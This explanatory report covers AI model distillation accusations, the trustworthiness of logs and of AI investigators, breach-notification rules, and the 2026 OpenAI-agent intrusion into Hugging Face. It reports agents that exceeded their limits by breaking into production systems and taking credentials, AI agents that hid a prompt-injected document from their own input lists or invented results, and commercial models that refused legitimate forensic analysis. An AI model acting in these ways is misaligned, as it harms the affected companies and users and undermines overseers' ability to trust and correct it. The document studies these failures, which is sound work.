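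OpenAI described another campaign on September 30, 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. At an average of four prompts each, no single user would have stood out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

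In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI describes the activity only as "consistent with adversarial distillation" and adds that the operators did not compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI had seen somebody collect its models' hidden reasoning, but it left open whether anyone had trained a model on that reasoning.

### The advisory of September 2026

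The NSA, CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in their joint advisory that month. They wrote that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the intelligence agencies' usual scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%. The agencies did not qualify their claim of distillation in this way.

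Some of the details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek cannot have used either one for the original R1, which the agencies date to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These problems are a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as an established fact, though they don't refute the accusation.

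The agencies also concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, but scale can't establish that. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens would usually be less than 1% of the total. Those tokens could still matter a great deal in the last stage of training, which uses much less data. Only the companies' training records could show which stage used the answers and what difference they made.

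The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by July 23, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to collect the data and train on it. That is probably enough time to fine-tune a nearly finished model but not to build one from scratch. The campaign that OpenAI reported peaked after July 23, so it is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained that version of Kimi K3.

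### The replies

The White House had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 over the summer. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that there was no evidence for any distillation claim about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wouldn't confirm that anyone had distilled it, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. These objections came before the advisory. The agencies then named the models they believed Moonshot had used, which is also an allegation.

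In November, Reuters reported a US official's account of the Chinese government's position at talks in Chengdu in July. According to the US official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator and Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters.

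The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

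### Stolen weights, breach of terms or suspected distillation

| What the evidence establishes | Words that fit |
|---|---|
| Somebody outside has a copy of the weights that nobody approved | "Stolen weights" |
| An intruder read the weight file, and a matching volume then left for an unknown address | "Very likely stole the weights" |
| An intruder reached the weight store, but too little traffic left | "Gained access to the weights", with the volume, the routes logged and the compression a theft would have needed |
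| Accounts broke the provider's rules | "Breach of terms" |
| Those accounts sent requests suited to training, and the trail leads to a rival | "Suspected distillation" |
| The rival's own records describe training on the answers | "Distillation", for the model in those records |

Breaking a provider's terms and distilling its model are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. If Anthropic's identification is right, MiniMax broke Anthropic's terms, but it is still an inference that MiniMax trained a model on the outputs. Alibaba's researchers, by contrast, described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for training smaller Qwen models. It is less clear whether this broke OpenAI's terms, because they restrict using outputs to develop competing models but allow exceptions.

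"Theft" is the hardest word to justify for distillation. At the Chengdu talks, US officials warned only that some of the activity *could* amount to theft of intellectual property. American developers also have reasons to be careful with the word. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations accusing them of illegally training on copyrighted work.

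## How far can the logs, and the AI systems that read them, be trusted?

The insurer's report on its September theft relies on two logs, one of storage reads from 02:10 to 02:41 and one of a transfer from 02:58 to 03:14. An intruder may be able to change a network's logs, and logs can also be wrong by accident. Even when every entry is correct, an investigator can misread one or miss the one that matters. AI systems now do some of this reading, as they did when Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion.

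### What makes a log usable as evidence

If the clock behind the insurer's flow records was an hour fast because of a daylight-saving setting, the transfer actually ran from 01:58 to 02:14. The stolen key was first used to read a claim file at 02:10, so only the last quarter of the transfer could have contained claim files. That would remove most of the case for exfiltration. Companies prevent this problem by setting all their machines from one time source. If they haven't, an investigator can look for an event that appears in both logs, measure the difference between its two timestamps, and state the correction in the report.

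A log is safest on a separate machine that an intruder can't reach. Each system sends its entries there immediately, and nobody, including the company's own administrators, can change or delete them before a set date. This protects an entry only after it arrives. If an intruder already controls the system that writes the entries, the separate machine will store false ones too.

Investigators who copy a log should record who copied it, when, from which machine and with which tool, and who has held the copy since. They should also hash the copy. The hash can reveal later changes but not earlier ones, so the report should give the time of copying.

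Agreement between two logs is good evidence only if the same person couldn't have altered both. Two logs on one server that can be changed with the same administrator password amount to one source. Independent confirmation is often unavailable. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues simulated attacks based on published reports and worked out which records were enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. In their main study, logs from individual computers were enough for 85.3% of the actions and network logs for 37.3%, but either kind was enough on its own for only 25.3%. For the rest, an investigator could not have used one kind of log to confirm the other.

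Other companies may have useful records. Staeves and colleagues point out that data about an AI system's users often goes to third parties, who may still have it after the operator deletes its own copy. Backups can also show what a system looked like on a particular date.

### When someone may have altered the logs

If an intruder could have changed some of the logs, an investigator first works out which ones the intruder's accounts could write to, and from when. She can still use entries that reached protected storage before then.

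In the exposed logs, an entry that incriminates the intruder is still worth something, because the intruder had little reason to invent it. An entry that points to somebody else deserves more suspicion. A missing entry is worth very little, since removing entries is what an intruder would most want to do. The insurer could write:

"From 02:10 the intruder had an administrator account on the report server and could have changed its logs, so we have drawn no conclusion from missing entries. Our internet provider's records, which the intruder could not reach, show that the server sent 1.2 GB to an outside address between 02:58 and 03:14. We do not know which files the server sent."

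An intruder who could have changed the logs may have left them alone. A difference between the server's own log and the protected copy would be better evidence of tampering, once the investigator has ruled out a network fault that lost some entries on the way to the copy.

### AI systems as investigators

How well AI systems investigate depends heavily on the information they start with. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave models 57 tables of logs from a fictional company and asked 589 questions, each starting from a known alert. The best score in the version presented in 2026 was 0.606 out of 1, by Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

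In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw log records at a time and told them to mark the malicious events, with no question or hint to start from. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, marking 3.8% of the malicious events.

In *SecRespond* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 23 models on disk copies from ten hacked servers. Between 30% and 40% of the attackers' actions had set off an alert, and the rest left only traces on the disk. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score for finding the problems, 79% across nine servers (it refused to work on the tenth). The models usually found what the alerts pointed to but rarely searched the rest of the disk.

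AI systems also report things that have nothing to do with the attack. In *LEGION*, a November study from a security company, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.5 a single alert and the logs of a simulated company. The agents found 82–88% of the attack's traces, such as web and email addresses, but only 61–72% of the traces they reported belonged to the attack. A company that blocked or named everything on such a list would be wrong about roughly one item in three. The agents did badly when the thief was an employee with a valid password, finding only 50–66% of the relevant events when someone downloaded files in bulk before resigning.

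Models make further errors when they put the evidence together. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on reconstructing attacks step by step, and the best result was 39.6% of 849 steps. GPT-5.5 came across 84.5% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 61.9% of it. The larger models' most common error was putting events in the wrong order, which is a serious mistake in a theft case.

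On average, the eleven models in *APTInvestBench* found enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but the citations in their reports supported only 25%. Performance varied widely between models. With all the logs available, GPT-6-Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions, and newer models would probably do better still. Results were also unstable. When the researchers removed the network logs, the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained the evidence. The reports supported some new actions instead, so the share of actions with enough citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

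An AI search that finds nothing, like a human analyst's, is reassuring only if it would probably have detected a theft. If the AI system had a 44% chance of detecting one, finding nothing in complete logs would lower the chance of exfiltration only from 30% to 19%. The benchmark figures are a rough guide to the chance of detection, because a theft involves several actions and the system might detect any one of them.

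Attackers can't fully rely on AI systems either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign carried out largely by its own model, Claude. Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check them. Defenders have at least as much reason to check, but it is harder for them. An attacker can test a stolen password by trying it, while a defender has only the records to check whether a file was stolen last month.

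### An agent's account of its own actions

When an AI agent is itself under investigation, it will usually explain what it did if asked. The model generates this explanation like any other output, so it may not match the process that led to the action. An investigator can use it as a lead but should check it against records made by other software, such as the network logs and the tool-call log kept by the program that runs the agent's tools.

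Suppose the insurer's assistant reports that it emailed a repair estimate to a customer. The tool-call log shows two recipients, one of them a roofing firm, and the mail server's log confirms that both messages were sent. The insurer can state as fact that the assistant sent the estimate to both. If the assistant says the customer had asked for this, the investigator has to find the request before repeating that claim in the report.

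Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had agents work in a simulated bank and list the inputs behind each action. In four trials, the agent took an unauthorised action after reading a document with planted instructions, and each time it left that document off its list for the action. An investigator who relied on those lists would have missed the most important document. All four trials involved the same small model and task, so they don't show how common such omissions are.

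The researchers then tested how well other AI systems could reconstruct such actions from the records. An agent's list might name an input only as "in-3", with a separate table showing which record that was. Without the table, the right answer is that the record can't be identified. Claude Sonnet still named a record in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the missing table. It named the correct record in 22 of them, so someone who checked only whether its answers were correct would have missed most of the unsupported ones.

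Operators have to save this kind of information before anything goes wrong.

- Without the full prompt, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a planted instruction or an ordinary fault caused the action.
- Without the retrieved text, she can open only today's version of the document, which somebody may have edited since.
- Without the model version, she may rerun the request on a different model and learn little about the one that acted.

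*When the AI lies to its own logs*, a blog post on incident response, says without giving a source that many operators keep such records for only seven to thirty days. It also warns against letting an agent write to its own log, because planted instructions could then affect the log.

### Checking an AI-drafted report sentence by sentence

Models also add unsupported statements even when people have already selected the evidence for them. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Gemini, Llama and Qwen wrote six reports on data from two Android phones. The researchers excluded 17 of the 612 claims in these reports. Of the remaining 595 claims, 163 (27%) had no support in the evidence, though only four contradicted it.

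For the first phone, all three models included all 27 facts the researchers were looking for. But Llama gave valid references for none of the 135 claims that needed one, while Gemini gave them for 168 out of 189. For the second phone, the researchers set the rules so there was nothing to report, and the models still made 65 claims. The second phone was a deliberate stress test, and each model wrote only one report per phone, so 27% isn't a general error rate.

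An investigator can catch most such claims with a procedure much like the one the researchers used for scoring.

1. She makes hashed, read-only copies of the logs and gives every entry a permanent number.
2. The AI system drafts the report from these copies in short sentences, each with the numbers of the entries that support it.
3. A simple program flags every sentence that has no number or has one that doesn't exist.
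4. A person opens each cited entry and compares it with the sentence, including the account, the action, the time and the amount.
5. If the entries don't support the sentence, the person removes it or cuts it back to what they do establish.
6. A second person repeats the comparison independently, and the two settle any disagreements.

Someone has to read the log entries cited in a report, because a report can cite a genuine entry for a claim that goes beyond what the entry supports. Wang, Li and colleagues give examples from reports written with MiniMax-M3, which performed much worse than the best models in their test.

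| What the cited records established | What needed further evidence |
|---|---|
| Two connections about 75 minutes apart | The program made contact every ten minutes |
| Somebody created a scheduled task | The task later ran |
| A command on the machine contacted an internal address | An outsider tricked the server into making the request |

A program that checked only whether the entry numbers existed would have passed all three.

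Checking the cited records is manageable because the AI system has already done most of the searching. In one run, GPT-6-Astra retrieved 152 records of a simulated attack and cited 39 of them in 17 statements. A person who spent three minutes on each cited record could open all 39 in about two hours.

But checking sentences doesn't reveal what the report left out. That report's citations supported only 10 of the 13 actions that the logs could establish, although the model had retrieved enough evidence for all 13. So before deleting a sentence that its citations don't support, the person should look through the other records the AI system retrieved. Somebody also has to search the logs separately for events the draft never mentions.

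No single log entry can confirm a claim such as "Nobody exfiltrated any data", so the person checking it has to check the search behind it, by confirming which logs and dates the search covered and running it again. It also helps to add a record of a test transfer to a copy of the logs and see whether the AI system finds it.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test with 794 cases, assumes there was no security activity unless the agent produces concrete evidence beyond the original alert. This sensibly stops an agent from getting credit for repeating the alert, but a company's report can't make the same assumption. The insurer could write instead: "We searched the network logs for September 8 to 10 with an AI system and found no other large transfer. The system found 17 of the 20 test transfers we had added to a copy of the logs."

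## What must be reported before the facts are established?

Checking a report against its log entries can take weeks, and the law often requires a company to notify somebody sooner. The company may have to write to thousands of people about a theft it has not yet confirmed, so its letters are not evidence that the theft happened.

### Six rules compared

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | How sure the company must be |
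|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Reasonably certain that an incident compromised personal data |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health data that the rules don't permit | 60 calendar days after discovery at the latest | It must notify unless it can show a low probability of compromise |
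| SEC rule for listed companies (Item 1.05) | The company decides that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days after that decision | Sure that the incident is material, but not of every fact about it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A link between the system and the harm is at least reasonably likely |
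| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including exfiltration of its weights | 5 days after becoming aware | The model's involvement is at least reasonably likely |
| California's SB 53 | Access to, change of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, without authority, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Somebody has already been hurt |

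None of these rules attaches a percentage to its standard, so a company can't simply look up its obligation on the ICD 203 scale.

The GDPR's 72-hour period for reporting a personal data breach begins when a company becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), takes this to mean having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. A company may investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin, but it must start promptly, and the EDPB expects the investigation to take long only in exceptional cases.

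The EDPB gives the example of a company that loses a USB key with unencrypted customer data. The company usually can't find out whether anyone read the data, but it still has to report the loss because it knows the key is gone. If someone later finds the key in the company's offices, the company asks the regulator to amend the notice. A company in doubt has good reason to report, because there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, while failing to report a real one can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting these reports to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies.

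The US health rules put the burden of proof on the company. Under *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), in the text current to June 2026, any access that the rules don't permit counts as a breach unless the company demonstrates a low probability that the data were compromised. It must consider at least four factors: how sensitive the data are, who got them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the company has reduced the risk. The 60-day notification period starts when the company discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a company can't delay the deadline by not reading its logs.

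The SEC's reporting deadline runs from when the company judges an incident to be material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains that the company must add any facts missing from its first filing within four business days of learning them. Companies were still reporting under the rule in June 2026, although financial trade groups had asked the SEC to abolish it.

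### The EU's rules for AI systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission.

This restriction could affect a company that wants to roll its model back to an earlier version within the hour. It covers alterations made as part of an investigation, and whether that includes an emergency rollback is debatable. The safest course is to disconnect the system, make the forensic copies described earlier, inform the authority, and only then make changes.

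Few companies have to do this yet. EU amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little to apply to before those dates because the delayed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk. The amendments also send some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including those about systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

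The code of practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. After the first report, a developer that has signed it sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Of the six rules, it comes closest to requiring prompt notice of stolen weights simply because they were stolen.

### Stolen weights in California

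SB 53 lists access, modification and exfiltration separately, which most laws don't. But the provision applies only if the event "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act. If an intruder copied all of a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, this provision would not require the developer to tell the state. By contrast, an EU company that loses a USB key full of customer records has to tell its regulator within three days.

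The Act has three other triggers, two of which also require actual harm. The third is a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why this trigger is hard to apply. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer may be unable to tell whether a model deceived anyone until it has finished the investigation that the report was supposed to prompt. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

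State officials said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fell short of the Act's threshold. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, said California was still working out how to implement the Act and argued that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

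A required report can contain little detail. It has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to include the logs or explain what they don't cover.

### Access or acquisition

In the US, a company's duty to notify customers generally depends on evidence that someone accessed or acquired personal information without authorization, as Salour and colleagues explain. State laws differ on whether access alone is enough, and the difference matters most when logs are missing. California's general data breach law, which is separate from SB 53, refers to information that an unauthorized person acquired or is reasonably believed to have acquired, while Florida's refers to unauthorized access.

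Suppose an intruder signs in to an employee's mailbox containing 400 customers' bank details. There is a log of the sign-in, but nobody had switched on the log that records which messages the account opened or downloaded.

| What the law asks | With only the sign-in log | With complete logs that show no opened or downloaded messages |
|---|---|---|
| Was there access? | The company probably has to notify, because the intruder was inside the mailbox | It can argue that nobody reached the bank details |
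| Was there acquisition? | It can argue that it has no evidence of copying | It has good evidence that there was none |
| Can the company show a low probability of compromise? | No, so it has to notify | Probably, so it may not have to |

Keeping poor logs reduces what a company must report under a strict acquisition test but increases it under a presumption of breach. The presumption seems the better rule where the data are sensitive, because it gives companies a reason to pay for logs before an incident. But it will also lead companies to notify many people of thefts that never happened.

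Missing access logs can matter less if the data was encrypted. If an intruder reached only well-encrypted files and the key is safe, the EDPB considers a risk to people unlikely, and a company with a backup may not have to notify anyone. The US health rules likewise cover only data that an outsider could read or use. In both cases the company needs evidence about the encryption and the key, and that evidence may be available even if the access logs are missing.

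The GDPR's definition of a breach also includes unauthorized alteration. An intruder who rewrites customer letters in a training set has caused a personal data breach, even without taking any of them. If the intruder alters a weight file and no personal data are affected, the GDPR doesn't require a report.

### One break-in under three rules

Suppose the insurer also sells health plans in the United States and travel policies in France, and its shares trade in New York. On Saturday, October 3, someone uses a stolen password to enter a server that holds 12,000 medical claims, which the insurer uses to fine-tune its assistant. Of these, 9,000 are from American health plan members and 3,000 from French travellers.

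On Monday morning, an engineer notices the sign-in. According to the log, the session lasted three hours. The server did not log which files the account opened, and the firewall keeps traffic records for only 24 hours, so Saturday's are gone. By 5 p.m. on Tuesday, the team has confirmed that the employee was asleep at the time and that the account could open all 12,000 claims.

**GDPR.** It would be sensible for the insurer to treat Tuesday at 5 p.m. as the moment it became aware of a breach and notify the French regulator by 5 p.m. on Friday, October 9. It could argue that it isn't yet aware, because nobody knows whether the intruder opened a file, but there are no logs that could make it more certain. The notice can give an approximate number of people and leave the rest for later. The threshold for telling the travellers is higher, a likely *high* risk to them, but medical details in a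 criminal's hands would probably meet it. The missing logs may be a separate offence, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to detect breaches.

Under US health rules, a breach is presumed if the three-hour session counts as access to the claims, which is the cautious reading. The claims include names and diagnoses, the intruder is unknown, and changing the password doesn't retrieve any copies. The insurer can't say whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. Without logs, the initial 30% estimate of theft would stand, which would be hard to call a low probability. The insurer has to write to the 9,000 members without unreasonable delay, and by December 4 at the latest. It also has to notify the US health department, and prominent media in any state where more than 500 of the members live.

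**SEC.** The insurer has to decide whether the break-in is material, meaning that it matters to investors. For a company with billions in revenue, 12,000 claims may not be material, in which case it doesn't have to file under Item 1.05. If it decides on Thursday, October 15, that the break-in is material, the filing is due on Wednesday, October 21.

The same sign-in record can lead to a notice in France within days, thousands of letters in America within two months, and possibly no SEC filing. Journalists and investors cannot tell from the letters or the lack of a filing whether anyone stole the claims.

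If the server belonged to a company that hosts models for the insurer, the GDPR would require the host to tell the insurer without undue delay, and the host would not need to assess the risk first. The EDPB treats the insurer as aware once the host has told it.

### Should companies speak early?

People who favour early, broad statements argue that users can act on them. A patient who learns in October that a stranger may have her diagnosis can be suspicious of a caller who mentions it. If she isn't told until December, the caller may already have her money. A company that is allowed to wait for proof also controls how soon it arrives, since the company owns the logs and pays the investigators. Mayer Brown points out that how a company categorizes an AI incident can also affect whether it has to report it.

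Arnold and Llerena make a strong case that regulators should not make reporting depend on information that the report is meant to produce. They would require reports of events such as model theft even when nobody has been harmed. They think laws that require reports only after deaths or huge losses will mostly give governments information they already have.

The opposing argument is that people act on the first version they hear. Microsoft took six months to correct its mistaken explanation of how hackers got its signing key, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original. Mayer Brown notes that root causes are especially hard to confirm in AI incidents. A company that announces poisoning on the second day may have mistaken a bad system prompt for an attack.

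Broad warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. If the chance of theft is 30% in each of ten similar break-ins, about seven of the ten batches of letters will go to people whose data nobody took. The EDPB gives "notification fatigue" as a reason for the higher threshold for telling individuals. Regulators can be overwhelmed too. California's emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state doesn't want a report of every security incident at an AI company. The tens of thousands of test incidents that Axios counted suggest how many reports an unlimited duty could produce.

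Some companies also want fewer mandatory statements to investors. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), financial trade groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that the older, more flexible disclosure rules were adequate. A *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* had already made the same request. The older rules give a company more room to wait until it understands what happened, but also more room to say little. The SEC's October 2024 penalties concerned companies that had allegedly misused such flexibility.

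Reporting early is easier to justify for the event itself than for its cause and extent. "Someone entered this server" will probably still be true next month, but "hackers stole 12,000 medical files" may not be. Uncertain reports are also better suited to regulators, who can receive them in confidence and ask questions, than to customers, who usually get only one letter. SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

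Sometimes a company should delay even a true statement because it would warn the intruder. The US health rules require a company to delay a notice if a law enforcement official states that it would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security.

### A provisional notice

A company can give an early warning without claiming more than it knows if it states the unknowns. The insurer could write to its customers on October 9:

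"On October 3 someone used a stolen password to enter a server that holds medical claims from about 12,000 customers, including yours. We do not know whether they opened, copied or changed any claims. The server did not record which files the account opened, and our records of outgoing traffic from that day no longer exist. Please be suspicious of anyone who contacts you about your claims, and call us on the number on your card. We are examining the server's disk and will write again by October 30, whatever we find."

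The customer can act on this letter, and the insurer won't have to withdraw any of it if the disk shows that the intruder opened nothing. The letter leaves out the sentence "We have no evidence that anyone took your data", because the insurer had no logs to search.

Several of the laws already allow this approach. The GDPR lets companies send information in phases. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a simple notice could come first and a full report later when rapid reporting would interfere with stopping an incident. Under the SEC's rule, a company must identify in its first filing which required facts it doesn't yet have, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule*. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on June 25, 2026 and then amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data company sec-api.io.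 Anyone who read only the first filing would have had an outdated account, so each new version should state what has changed, and the old version should link to it.

A provisional notice doesn't remove the disagreement. Newspapers may still drop the words "we do not know" from the headline, and customers who get many such letters may stop reading them. A company can also leave a question open indefinitely because the answer would be embarrassing. When Hugging Face's intrusion became public in July 2026, it was unclear whether anyone had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED. A first notice can acceptably leave that kind of question open only if somebody is trying to answer it. The date promised in the insurer's letter helps because, if October 30 passes without a second letter, customers and regulators can ask why. If the disk examination finds nothing useful, the second letter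 should tell customers that the insurer will probably never know whether anyone copied their claims.

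## How did the claims about the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion hold up?

When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, 2026, it left open whether the intruders had affected any customer's or partner's data. Over the next ten weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and several outside groups published their findings, often using records that earlier reports had lacked. Most of the narrow claims held up. The corrections mainly concerned who was involved, the agents' goals and the contents of certain files. The list of stolen data also kept growing.

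### Ten weeks of reports

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users publish on the site). It said its software supply chain (its packaged server software and published packages) "was verified clean". It also said that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on.

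On July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit software flaws, and had reduced both models' safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27 and later corrected parts of it. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, published a 91-page investigation of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Swarm traces, a study by outsiders working from public information, followed on September 25.

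| Claim | What was said first | Records behind it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | July 16: some internal datasets and several credentials; effect on customers unknown | A log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents | July 27: five customer datasets, an internal database, and one stored secret holding 136 keys. August 26: the agents had run code on 41 production servers |
| Modification | July 16: no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces; supply chain "verified clean" | Not named at first; on July 27, matching hashes and a review of code changes | July 27: the agents had write access to code. August 26: they had changed one private code repository, but the change never shipped |
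| Exfiltration | July 16: access only. July 27: no bulk extraction from the internal database | The database's audit log and network flow records | July 31: outsiders had recovered stolen files. August 26: the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and a customer's private file |
| Poisoning | No claim that anyone had poisoned training data | None | Nothing |
| Who was responsible | July 16: an unknown model | The agents' logs, which didn't identify it | July 21: OpenAI's models. August 26: about 700 agents, most of the activity coming from an unreleased research model |

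### Logs from somebody else's machine

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, then matched those logs to records from its own platform. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which describes the roughly 17,600 actions as those "that we were able to recover". Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact count as 17,613, but this covers only the surviving records, which missed an unknown amount of the agents' activity.

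The agents also had administrator rights on the outside machine, so they could have changed its logs, though nobody has reported that they did. Hugging Face's own records provide a check on actions that reached its systems, but not on those that took place only on the outside machine.

The reported length of the attack depended on which records people meant, and Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half of them. In its August report, OpenAI starts the relevant events on July 8. OpenAI also reports that its agents used leaked user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face in May, during unrelated work, but it has no evidence connecting that to the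 July intrusion.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs weren't sent to another company. It says the analysis took hours instead of days.

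GLM-5.2 did two kinds of work. It helped decode scrambled commands and data, which is much easier to check because mistakes usually produce obvious gibberish. AI agents also separated real damage from decoys, which requires judgement, and the July 16 notice gives no error rate for this. The earlier caution about AI investigators applies mostly to this second task.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding. If investigators had put the chance that the agents took a particular password at 30%, finding no trace of it in that scan would have lowered the chance only to 24%.

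This is also a reason to be careful with the "several credentials" reported on July 16. By July 27, Hugging Face had reported that a single stored secret contained 136 keys. Fortunately, it hadn't waited for the full count. In its first notice, it said it was replacing secrets more widely as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

### Whose agents were they?

On July 16 Hugging Face said the unknown model might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken, or an open-weight model without safeguards. Neither was quite right, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself for a test. Hugging Face had clearly said that it didn't know. But an investigator who calculated a likelihood ratio for only those two explanations would have got a precise figure that left out the correct explanation.

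OpenAI connected the intrusion to activity on its own systems in stages. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, but there was no sign that it was linked to the break-in. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

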